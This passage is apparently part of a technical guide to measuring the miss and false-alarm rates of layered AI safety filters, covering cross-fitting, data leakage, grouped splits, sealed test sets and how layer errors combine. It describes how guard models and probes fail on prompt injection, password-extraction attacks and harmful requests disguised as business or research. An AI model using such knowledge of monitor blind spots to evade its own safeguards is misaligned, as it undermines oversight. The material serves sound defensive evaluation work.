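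4. Train each layer again on all *K* folds, then freeze, calibrate and test as before.

Biostatisticians use a version of cross-fitting under the name Super Learner. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, give a tutorial on it. Their default fusion rule is a weighted sum. If *z*ᵢₗ is the out-of-fold score of layer *l* on example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, the method looks for the weights *α*ₗ that minimise

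Σᵢ ( *y*ᵢ − Σₗ *α*ₗ*z*ᵢₗ )², with every *α*ₗ ≥ 0

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Because no weight can be negative, a higher score from one layer never lowers the total.

With more folds, each copy trains on more data and behaves more like the final layer. Each copy trains on 80% of the examples with five folds, and on 95% with 20. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) usually recommend between 2 and 20 folds, with more when data is scarce, in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*. They measure scarcity by an "effective sample size", the smaller of *n* and five times the number of examples in the rarer class. By this rule of thumb, 360 harmful and 20,000 harmless examples count as only 1,800.

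Phillips and colleagues add two rules that matter for safety data. First, related examples have to go into the same fold. For a safety stack, this would include rewordings of one attack, since otherwise a copy will train on one wording and score another. Second, any selection of inputs that depends on the labels has to be repeated inside each fold. This applies when a developer picks the depth of the language model whose activations best separate harmful from harmless text. Choosing the depth once on all the data would leak every label into the out-of-fold scores.

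### Why refitting shifts the scores

The fusion data comes from copies of each layer that were trained on part of the examples. The final layer in the finished stack trains on all of them, perhaps from a different random starting point, so its weights and scores will differ from those of the copies. With more data, a probe may give harmful and harmless text scores that are further apart, or score both slightly higher.

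The fusion rule usually still works despite this. It depends mainly on the layers' relative reliability, which changes little if the copies had nearly as much training data as the refitted layers. A threshold is more sensitive because it depends on exactly where the scores fall. Suppose the stack's out-of-fold scores for harmless items follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If the refitted layers spread those scores 15% more widely around the same centre, 2.2% of harmless items will exceed the threshold. The developer therefore has to set thresholds after refitting, using examples on which the refitted layers didn't train.

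A shift of this kind can leave AUROC almost unchanged. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) made 18 comparisons in which they kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. The threshold was supposed to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of those 11. These figures don't estimate the effect of refitting, because refitting a probe on a few more examples is a much smaller change than replacing the model it reads, but they show that many scores can cross a threshold while their order hardly changes.

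### Which layers can be retrained K times

Cross-fitting with *K* folds requires *K* + 1 trainings of each layer, as *Super learning in the SAS system* (2018) notes. For a probe, these trainings take little compute because the developer runs the language model over the examples once, stores the activations, and reuses them for every training. Another ten trainings would add little work for a team that already tries many random starting points, as Kramár and colleagues did.

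Fine-tuning a guard model can mean adjusting billions of weights and running the whole model over the training texts. If one run takes a day, ten-fold cross-fitting takes eleven days, and the developer has to repeat it after every change to the training recipe, so a separate fusion set is usually the better choice. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same compromise for image classifiers, choosing the weights for combining deep networks with a single split instead of *K* folds.

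A stack can also mix the two methods. If the guard model was trained only on other text, the developer needs to cross-fit only the probe. The fusion table then has out-of-fold scores in the probe's column and ordinary scores in the guard model's column.

### Cross-validating the test as well

Nested cross-validation also rotates the test set. The developer divides all the examples into outer folds, holds one out, and carries out the entire procedure on the rest, including inner cross-fitting and setting thresholds. The developer then runs the resulting stack on the held-out fold. Repeating this for every outer fold gives each example a decision from a stack built without it.

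*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) uses this design to predict survey answers. Inside each outer fold, a five-fold procedure fits the rule that combines three prediction methods. The final prediction for each respondent comes from a model that was not trained on that respondent.

With five outer and five inner folds, the measurement requires training each layer 5 × 6 = 30 times, plus six more times to build the final stack. The result is an average over five stacks, each built from 80% of the data with its own thresholds, and none of them is the stack that users will get. When there are too few examples for a separate test set, this average is a good estimate of how well the procedure works. A developer who has to report the miss rate of a particular frozen stack should keep a separate test set if possible.

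It is also easy to leave one choice out of the cross-fitting. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* compares the best result across all its cascade settings with a cross-fitted result, which uses some items to choose the settings and others to measure them. But the judges were ordered by their accuracy on the full sample. The paper acknowledges this and describes the comparison as a check on only the choice of rates and thresholds.

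### Dividing 600 harmful examples

Suppose a developer has 600 harmful examples, 20,000 harmless ones, and a stack whose true miss rate is 5%. The stack adds the scores of a probe and a small guard model, both of which take little compute to retrain. The table shows four ways to use the harmful examples. The last column gives the standard error of the measured miss rate, which is how much the measured rate typically differs from the true one by chance.

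| Plan | Final layer training | Fusion | Thresholds | Test | Expected misses in test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way split | 240 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 6 | 2.0 points |
| Cross-fitting, larger training pool | 360 | the same 360 | 120 | 120 | 6 | 2.0 points |
| Cross-fitting, larger test set | 240 | the same 240 | 120 | 240 | 12 | 1.4 points |
| Cross-fitting, thresholds from harmless items | 240 | the same 240 | 0 | 360 | 18 | 1.1 points |

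Cross-fitting frees the 120 examples that the four-way split reserved for fusion. The developer can use them to train better layers or to double the test set. In both cases, the fusion rule also gets more data than before.

The last plan also takes the harmful examples out of the calibration set. The loss is limited, because 120 harmful examples are a poor basis for a threshold anyway. To miss 5% of them, the developer would place the threshold just above the six lowest scores, so its position would depend on a few unusual examples. The expected miss rate on new examples would be 5.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points across calibration sets. Harmless examples are more plentiful. If the developer uses 20,000 of them to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the standard deviation of the false-positive rate on new examples is 0.07 points.

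*DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, chooses its thresholds using only safe sequences of agent actions, to meet a limit on false alarms, and keeps them fixed for the test. The method would work for a cascade too. For example, to block 0.1% of harmless items, or 20 of the 20,000, the developer could let the probe escalate 5%, or 1,000, and set the guard model's threshold to flag 2% of those.

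The drawback is that the developer controls only the false alarm rate and has to accept the resulting miss rate. If the test shows a miss rate of 12% and the developer lowers the threshold in response, the test set has become a calibration set. A developer who must meet a fixed target for misses will need harmful examples for calibration.

A developer who can't retrain the guard model can free up examples in other ways. Replacing the fitted sum with a fixed rule and setting thresholds on harmless items would leave 240 examples for training and 360 for the test, the same as the last plan in the table but without any extra training. However, the fixed rule ignores differences in quality between the layers. The developer could also use one set for both fusion and thresholds, which is safe enough with two or three fitted weights but not with a flexible fusion rule.

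I would keep the test set separate and merge the other roles in steps, starting with the least harmful. I would first set thresholds using only harmless items, if a limit on false alarms is an acceptable way to define them, then cross-fit the layers that take little compute to retrain, and only then share a set between fusion and calibration.

### The split in COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade for Chinese-language prompts about law and compliance. A fast classifier based on word frequencies blocks or releases any prompt on which its confidence is at least 0.70, and the rest go to a small language model with 322 million parameters. Chen divided 3,551 prompts into 2,485 for training, 533 for validation and 533 for testing, and chose the 0.70 threshold on the validation set alone. Chen says this three-way split keeps the calibration free of leakage.

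Three sets are enough for this design because the cascade has no fitted fusion rule and the second model picks the more probable label, which leaves no threshold to set on escalated items. Chen calls the classifier's probabilities "validation-calibrated", so the same validation prompts were apparently used both to calibrate probabilities and to choose the confidence limit. Chen doesn't say which data decided when to stop training. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, is more explicit. It uses one validation set to decide when to stop training and to choose a threshold, keeps a separate partition for probability calibration, and tests on a different data set.

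Sharing the validation set probably did little harm in Chen's case. The confidence limit is a single number, and it may have been chosen more for speed than for accuracy. A choice that depends on speed can't overfit the labels. Chen gives 50 milliseconds as the typical time limit for such a filter. By the paper's figures, a confidence limit of 0.80 would escalate about a third of prompts and take about 56 milliseconds on average, while 0.70 took 42.

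The results raise more serious questions. The headline accuracy of 98.85% comes from 607 prompts in an earlier test file, and Chen doesn't explain how they relate to the three-way split. If the split was random over all 3,551 prompts and included these, about 425 of the 607 would be in the new training set and 91 in the validation set. The headline figure could still reflect performance on unseen prompts if Chen trained that model on the earlier training file. The figure also seems to describe only part of the system. On a slightly larger version of the test, with 635 prompts, COGNIT-Guard's reported accuracy and false-positive rate are identical to those of the second model running on every prompt, without the cascade.

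The cascade ran live on 130 prompts from the held-out test set, 82 of them harmful. It missed one harmful prompt and made no other errors. Only seven prompts reached the second model, which got all seven right, so the test provides very little evidence about how well that model handles escalated prompts.

Chen also tried several confidence limits on the 635 test prompts and judged 0.80 the best compromise, with no false positives among 238 harmless prompts. Because Chen chose that limit using the test prompts, its result is probably somewhat optimistic. A limit of 0.70 gave six false positives on the same harmless prompts, a rate of 2.5%. The live run at 0.70 had none among 48 harmless prompts, but a cascade with a true rate of 2.5% would produce that result about 29% of the time.

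## When is a test example really unseen?

Dividing the data by role keeps a test example out of the training file, but that file may still contain the same request in other words, other prompts built from the same template, or text collected from the same website. A layer trained on those will usually do better on the test example than on what users send after release. So a claim that a stack was tested on unseen data should specify what was unseen: the exact text, the template, the author or the whole source.

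### Copies, rewordings and templates

A check for exact copies can miss some if it searches only part of each example. Before fine-tuning the language model whose activations their probe reads, Shire and Kim removed any training example whose prompt appeared word for word in their evaluation data. This removed 7,598 examples from one public collection of conversations. But they checked only the field labelled as the prompt, and some of the conversations contained evaluation prompts in other user turns. They also found eight pairs of prompts that differed only in capitalization or spacing and were split between sets that should have been separate.

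Rewordings are harder to find. Developers often enlarge a small class of examples by generating altered copies. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), the training data for the smallest class had 350 original posts and 24,333 derived copies, or about 70 per post. If someone splits such data at random, nearly every test record in that class will come from the same post as a training record. A check for shared wording finds only the records that still resemble each other, so the researchers also traced each record to its original post and kept all records from the same post on one side of the split.

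Even small families cause this. If an attack exists in five wordings and 70% of all examples go to training at random, the chance that a wording in the test set has at least one of the other four in training is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, measures the overlap with a leakage rate, the share of test items that have a near-duplicate in the training set. The rate is 75% for a random split of its images and zero for a split that keeps near-duplicates together.

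Suppose a stack's test set has a leakage rate of 60%, and the stack misses 2% of the test items with a relative in training and 15% of the others. The reported miss rate will be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%, less than half the rate for new attacks. (These numbers are invented.)

Most automatic checks miss paraphrased test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks. These are training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. They then ran the filters that AI developers use to remove test items from training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

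Removing every duplicate might not be enough either. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a set of reasoning problems, then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, although the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the second half. Accuracy didn't rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so the comparison is weak. The model had apparently learned something about how this set was made. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. These experiments didn't test safety filters, but safety data sets also have recognisable patterns.

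### When the data set gives away the label

Many public safety data sets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones. A layer that can recognise the data set from its formatting or typical length can therefore label a prompt correctly without using its content. If the test examples come from the same data sets, it will label those correctly too.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for probes. The study used 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. After Fomin merged two nearly identical sets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless.

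Fomin tested the probes in two ways. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixes all the data sets and holds out a random fifth of the prompts, so every data set appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a probe on 16 data sets, tests it on the seventeenth, and repeats this for each set. For each method, Fomin pooled the scores for all held-out prompts and calculated one AUROC.

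Under cross-validation, probes on all four language models had an AUROC of at least 0.996. When whole data sets were left out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.845 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B. Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the printed figures for the smallest model imply 16.9.

Six of the data sets came with official test sets of their own. The Llama probe did nearly as well on those as cross-validation suggested, because their prompts came from the same sources as its training data:

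| Data set | Contents | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the whole set left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps run from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two columns use somewhat different samples of each set, but this is unlikely to account for the large gaps. When a set has only one label, its accuracy directly gives the rate of misses or false alarms. The probe missed 0.5% of Mosscap's password attacks when it had trained on other Mosscap attacks, and 20.6% when it hadn't. Without Enron in its training data, it flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless business emails, up from 0.8%. Two other sets contained emails, mostly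 with planted attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat an email as a sign of an attack.

A shared template could also have helped a probe classify the Mosscap prompts. Every Mosscap prompt in the study came with the same system message about keeping a password secret, so a probe that had learned to recognise this message would have classified them all correctly.

### How strong is the evidence for shortcuts?

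The data sets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers. Most of these numbers are zero, and each ideally stands for one concept.

To see whether the safety classifier relied on such clues, Fomin took the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights and retrained the classifier with each data set left out in turn. Fomin counted a feature as a data-set shortcut if its weight fell below half its original value in any of these runs. By this rule, 28% of the features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% were for Gemma. These figures are sensitive to the cut-off. For Llama, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 gives 14%, and raising it to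 0.7 gives 56%.

A feature's weight can also fall even if the feature isn't a shortcut. Mosscap had nearly all the password attacks, so a feature that really detects attempts to extract a password should lose weight when Mosscap is removed. Mosscap accounted for more of the shortcut features than any other dataset.

Removing the 14 features lowered the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim they cause the gap. Better evidence came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the data set. This lowered accuracy on left-out sets by 1.75 points on average, while deleting 16 random directions hardly changed it. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about its harmfulness in the activations, which would explain why none of the seven remedies Fomin tried, such as reweighting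 the data sets, came close to closing the gap.

### Is leaving out a whole data set too harsh?

Leaving out a data set can remove the only examples of an attack type, as well as clues to the data's source. A developer who has examples of password attacks will train on them, so testing a probe that was trained without any may seem unfair. Fomin's results for plain harmful requests, which came from two data sets, show how much this can matter. Accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin left out one set at a time and 44.6% when both were left out. For planted instructions, which came from three sets, accuracy was almost the same whether Fomin left out one set at a time (62.3%) or all three (61.6%), so training on some of those sets apparently helped the probe little on the others.

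What counts as harmful also varies between data sets. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, put seven public benchmarks into a common format and found that one labels immoral actions, another labels toxic statements about groups, and others label dangerous requests. If a layer trained on dangerous requests releases a description of someone behaving badly, that counts as a miss on the benchmark that labels immoral actions, although the developer might not want to block that text. Hu also found that several guard models missed harmful items more often outside the categories their documentation covers.

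Pooling can lower the AUROC further, even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The pooled AUROC ranks scores from 17 different probes together, and a probe trained without one data set may give generally higher or lower scores than the rest. Cross-validation largely avoids this problem because its five probes are trained on nearly the same mixture.

In other ways the test was lenient. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another data set, so some of the "left-out" harmless prompts were also in the training data. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin used the test results to choose which layer to report, picking the one where the probe did best on left-out data. And nobody was trying to get past these probes, as people would after release.

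I don't think the test is too harsh for a claim about new kinds of attack. It is probably too pessimistic as an estimate for all future traffic, since some attackers will reuse public prompts. If 70% of future password attacks resembled those in Mosscap and the other 30% were as unfamiliar as the left-out set, the probe's miss rate would be 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 20.6% = 6.5%. Nobody knows these shares in advance, so a developer should report both results and give the left-out result separately for each data set. An average would hide that the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one left-out set and 42.8% in another.

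The test's reliability also depends on how much of the training data the developer controls. *CorrectGuard* left out each of 13 data sets in turn when training models to predict a guardrail's errors. But the guardrails came from other companies, which may have trained them on any of the 13.

### Shared generators and borrowed labels

Developers who lack real attacks often ask a language model to write some. If one model writes 10,000 harmful conversations and the developer splits them at random, the training and test sets will share the phrases and kinds of attack that model tends to produce. Removing near-duplicates won't change this. The test then measures how well the stack recognises more output from the same model. A fairer test set would come from people or from an unrelated model with different instructions. The harmless examples should come from the same source as the harmful ones,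 so that a layer can't tell them apart by writing style.

Labels can also leak when a monitor in the stack produced them. Suppose a developer uses guard model G to label 1,000 responses that are all truly harmful. G flags 800, so the test set has 800 responses marked harmful and 200 marked harmless. The developer then tests a stack that includes G and blocks whatever any layer flags. The stack will appear to miss nothing, because G flags every response it labelled harmful. If the other layers catch half of the remaining 200, the real miss rate is 10%, and the test will count the 100 they catch as false alarms.

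A milder version occurs when G labels both a probe's training data and the test data. The probe then scores higher for copying G's mistakes. Using a different model as the grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from G's. Hu had two language models from different companies independently label 150 benchmark items. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.92 with each other, and 0.89 and 0.87 with the benchmarks' own labels. With so few items the difference could easily be chance, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. People who don't know the stack's verdict should label the items that decide a miss rate.

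### Public benchmarks in a guard model's training data

A developer who uses another company's guard model often can't find out what data it was trained on. That data may include the public benchmarks the developer plans to test with. Such overlap can go unnoticed even when the training data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of one benchmark's test set word for word in Olmo 3's training data, an error that Olmo 3's developers have since fixed.

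*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 novel ones that Young wrote for the study. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the novel ones. People often understate this as a fall from about 85% to about 34%. The 85.3% figure is the model's accuracy on all 1,445 prompts, including the novel ones.

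The novel and public prompts also differ in how many were harmful: 135 of the 145 novel prompts, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the novel set. But the different share of harmful prompts explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop in score. Based on the paper's totals, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful novel ones, depending on how many of the ten harmless novel prompts it got right. These estimates rely on totals that don't quite match the paper's list of sources, which adds up to 1,545 prompts.

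The difference in difficulty is more serious. The public prompts mostly ask for something openly harmful, while Young wrote the novel ones to look legitimate, mostly by presenting the request as business or research. One novel prompt printed in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and it isn't obvious that a guard should block that question. Young says that the study can't prove contamination and that unfamiliar prompt styles could also explain the gap.

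The models with the smallest gaps were not necessarily robust. Accuracy for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it started at 56.2%.

Nobody appears to have repeated Young's test in 2026 with a new set of prompts, but *CorrectGuard* ran the same Qwen3Guard model on 13 public data sets and reports an average accuracy of 68% and a miss rate of 46%. So the model also does badly on some public data. Most of the 13 sets contain planted instructions or attempts to extract information, which a guard built to detect harmful content may not cover. This suggests that the type of attack accounts for part of Young's gap.

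*GuardNet* reports a more extreme case. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but scored zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set published after the detector's release. It would probably have scored zero on older prompts of the same kind too, although *GuardNet* presents the result as a failure to generalise to new attacks. JBB-Behaviors contains plain harmful requests, while the detector looks for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. Fomin tested what seems to be the same detector and found that it caught every password attack, 73.6% of jailbreaks and no plain harmful requests.

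To separate familiarity from difficulty, a tester could write new prompts using the original benchmark's instructions, then compare the guard's miss rates on the new and original prompts. People who don't know which prompts are new would first need to confirm that both groups are equally hard. Test prompts written after the guard's last update can't have been in its training data, although similar older prompts could have been.

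### Keeping related examples together

The remedy for overlap within a developer's own data is to split by group. A group contains all the examples that share something a layer could learn, and the whole group goes into the same set. The choice of group determines what the result means:

| Group | What the test then measures |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate cluster | Misses on new texts |
| Template or attack family | Misses on new methods of attack |
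| Author or red-teamer | Misses on attacks by new people |
| Date, with the newest examples in the test set | Misses on attacks that appear later |
| Data set | Misses on text from new sources |

Grouping by author matters because a tester who finds a method that works will try it many times. Anthropic has split some of its data by red-teamer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, is an example of grouping by template. Its questions come in families that vary one underlying idea. In each subject, the researchers used 18 families to refine their scoring instructions and put the other 42 in the test set.

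Authors and templates are easy to group by if someone recorded them when collecting the data. Near-duplicate clusters have to come from the text. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of web pages in Somali, describes a typical procedure:

1. List every sequence of three consecutive words in each text.
2. For two texts, divide the number of distinct sequences they share by the number that occur in either. This is their Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.
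3. Link two texts if their similarity is at least 0.80.
4. Put all texts connected by links, directly or through other texts, in one cluster.

Comparing every pair of a million documents takes too long, so the researchers first select likely pairs with a method called MinHash. It reduces each text to 64 numbers, and the share of these that match between two texts estimates their similarity. The researchers divide the numbers into 16 bands of four and compare a pair exactly if all four numbers match in at least one band. A pair with similarity *s* has a 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶ chance of being selected, which is more than 99.9% at 0.8 and about 12% at 0.3. The procedure found 82,679 clusters containing 196,575 of the 1,077,804 documents. The researchers kept one document from each cluster, but someone splitting safety data can keep them all if each cluster stays within one split.

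Near-duplicate settings designed for web pages are often too strict for prompts. The question "why should I never mix these two cleaning products in a bucket" has 12 words and 10 three-word sequences. Changing "never" to "not" alters three of those sequences, so the two versions share seven of 13 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.54. With a threshold of 0.80, they would not count as near-duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also used 0.8, but with five-word sequences, so changing one word in a short prompt would reduce the similarity even more. Character sequences tolerate small edits better, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses seven-character sequences, warns that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can still have low similarity.

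A developer can find possible paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the programming data that Spiesberger and colleagues checked, only 60–85% of the pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The developer can either have a person or a language model check the possible matches, or group all of them and accept that some unrelated examples will be kept together.

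Linking texts through other texts can also produce very large clusters, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C even when A and C have little in common. If one cluster grows to half the data, there is no sensible way to split the data. *E-Waste-Bench* avoids long chains by comparing each new image only with the central image of each group. Two similar images can still end up in different groups if each is close to a different centre, so a developer who uses this method should check the finished split for remaining near-duplicates.

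Grouped splits usually give worse and less certain results. A test set with 120 harmful examples from 12 attack families contains much less information about new families than 120 unrelated attacks would, and one unusual family can change the miss rate by several percentage points.

### How a test set wears out

A test set can stop being unseen as developers use it, and this happens fastest when they read the examples the stack missed. Suppose a stack misses 20 of 200 harmful test examples, and a developer adds a rule for each miss. The next run shows no misses, but if the new rules catch only one in ten of the future attacks that the stack would otherwise have missed, the real miss rate has fallen only from 10% to 9%.

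Scores alone also reveal information about the test set, even if nobody reads an example. Picking the best of many versions makes a result look too good, and combining all the scores can inflate it further. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, half of them harmful, and 100 filters flag items by tossing a coin. The best filter will score about 54%. But if the developer reverses every filter that scored below 50% and lets all 100 vote, the vote will be right on about 60% of the test items and still only 50% of new ones. Developers of real filters build up the same kind of bias when they keep each change that improved the last test score.

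Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 as a way to slow this down. The developer can look freely at a working set, but can query the holdout set only through a program. For each query, such as the miss rate of a new version, the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the working set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with a small random amount added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also varies the threshold slightly at random.

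Suppose the threshold is three percentage points. Version 12 misses 6% of the working set and 7% of the holdout, so the program returns 6%, which the developer already knew. Version 13 misses 2% of the working set and 9% of the holdout, so the program might return 9.3%. The developer learns that the improvement was not real, but very little about any single holdout example. Because most results reveal almost nothing new, the holdout can support many more queries than an ordinary test set before the results become unreliable.

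The method needs a lot of data, so it suits rare harms poorly. With a true miss rate of 10% and 200 harmful examples in each set, the two measured rates will typically differ by about three points by chance. A threshold of three points would use up the budget on noise, and a much higher one would miss real overfitting. The guarantee also assumes that both sets are random samples from the same source, so it doesn't help when all the examples share a template.

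A sealed test set held by another party is simpler. Someone outside the development team collects and labels the examples, runs the frozen stack on them, and returns the miss rate and the false-positive rate but not the texts. The two sides agree in advance how many runs are allowed, since after a hundred runs the set would no longer work as unseen data, as with the coin-toss filters. If the stack runs on the developer's own servers, they also have to agree that nobody will read or train on the logs, which will contain the test prompts.

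When a sealed set will no longer be used for testing, the holder can release it for developers to read and replace it with a new one. Running the same frozen stack on both sets before the release shows whether the new set is about as hard as the old one. Otherwise, a change in the miss rate caused by a harder or easier set could be mistaken for a change in the stack.

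## Can the stack's miss rate be worked out from its layers' miss rates?

Calculating a stack's miss rate from one test of each layer would save a lot of work, because unseen harmful examples are scarce and become less useful for testing as they are reused. The usual method is to multiply the layers' miss rates, which is correct if the layers miss items independently of each other. For example, if two such layers each miss 10% of harmful items and the stack blocks whatever either one flags, the stack misses 1%. Real layers often miss the same items, which can make the stack's miss rate several times higher.

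### The exact formula for two layers

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two layers' miss rates on the same set of harmful items. The share of items that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' results across items, with a miss coded as 1 and a catch as 0. The formula holds however the layers work, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation.

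For two layers that each miss 10%, the square-root term is 0.09. With ρ = 0, the joint miss rate is 1%. Even a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, nearly four times as high.

The formula shows how much overlap between the layers' misses raises the stack's miss rate, but a developer can calculate ρ only after running both layers on the same items. At that point, it is easier to count the joint misses directly.

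A developer who doesn't know ρ can still bound the joint miss rate. It is at most the lower of the two layers' miss rates, and at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate is between 0% and 10%.

Correlations are hard to compare between pairs when the miss rates differ. If one layer misses 5% of items and the other 30%, the correlation can't exceed 0.35, and at 0.35 the second layer catches nothing that the first one missed. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports each correlation alongside the highest value the two miss rates allow, which is

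ρ_max = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / ( *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) ) ), where *p*₁ is the smaller rate.

### Three or more layers

With three layers, the stack's miss rate can't be worked out even from each layer's miss rate and the correlation of every pair. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items, and each pair misses 37 of them together, so that every correlation is 0.3. The 37 items could be the same for every pair, in which case the stack misses 37 items and the third layer catches nothing that the first two miss. Or there could be no item that all three layers miss, in which case the stack misses nothing.

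*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) gives an example of majority voting in which three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 items. The majority is right on only 17, fewer than any one classifier, even though the average correlation between the classifiers is slightly negative (−0.065), which looks like a good sign. For every item, at least one classifier is right. If all 30 items were harmful, a stack that blocked whatever any layer flagged would therefore miss none of them, while a majority vote would miss 13.

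### Adding up a cascade

A cascade misses any harmful item that a layer on its path releases, so its miss rate is a sum:

miss rate = (share the first layer releases) + (share it escalates) × (share of those that the second layer releases)

If the first layer releases 4% of harmful items and escalates the other 96%, and the second layer releases 5% of what it receives, the cascade misses 4% + 0.96 × 5% = 8.8%. The same calculation works when the first layer can also block items. If it releases 4%, blocks 60% and escalates 36%, and the second layer releases 10% of the escalated items, the cascade misses 4% + 0.36 × 10% = 7.6%.

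The formula is exact, however correlated the layers' misses are, provided that the second layer's miss rate is measured on escalated items. In the 8.8% example, suppose the second layer would also have missed half of the 4% of harmful items that never reached it. Tested alone on all harmful items, it would miss 4.8% + 2% = 6.8%. Using 6.8% in the formula instead of 5% would give 10.5%, when the stack's actual miss rate is still 8.8%.

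Overlapping misses make a simple cascade better, because an item that both layers would miss costs the cascade only one miss. The table shows this for two layers that each miss 10%:

| Correlation between misses | Miss rate if either flag blocks | Miss rate if only both flags block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Overlap between layers also affects the stack's false positive rate. If a flag from either layer blocks an item, then for the same individual false positive rates, layers that raise false alarms on the same harmless items refuse fewer users in total than layers that raise them on different ones.

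In a cascade, an escalated item is caught only if a later layer or a person blocks it. Yang tested a language-model judge that could answer "review", meaning that a person should decide. It missed 1.4% of harmful items if a review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, so a report should state whether anyone reads the escalated items.

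### Why layers miss the same items

The most general cause of joint misses is that some items are harder than others. Engineers worked this out for critical software, where several teams write separate versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) developed a probability model of such joint failures. The model's central idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that the chance of failure varies from one input to another.

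For a safety stack, let θ be the probability that a layer misses a particular harmful item. If two layers have the same θ for every item and otherwise err independently, their joint miss rate is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The variance in miss probability across items is zero only if every item is equally hard to catch. Suppose 80% of harmful items are easy and each of two layers misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each layer misses 42% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² ≈ 3.6%. Their misses have a correlation of 0.28, even though neither layer influences the other.

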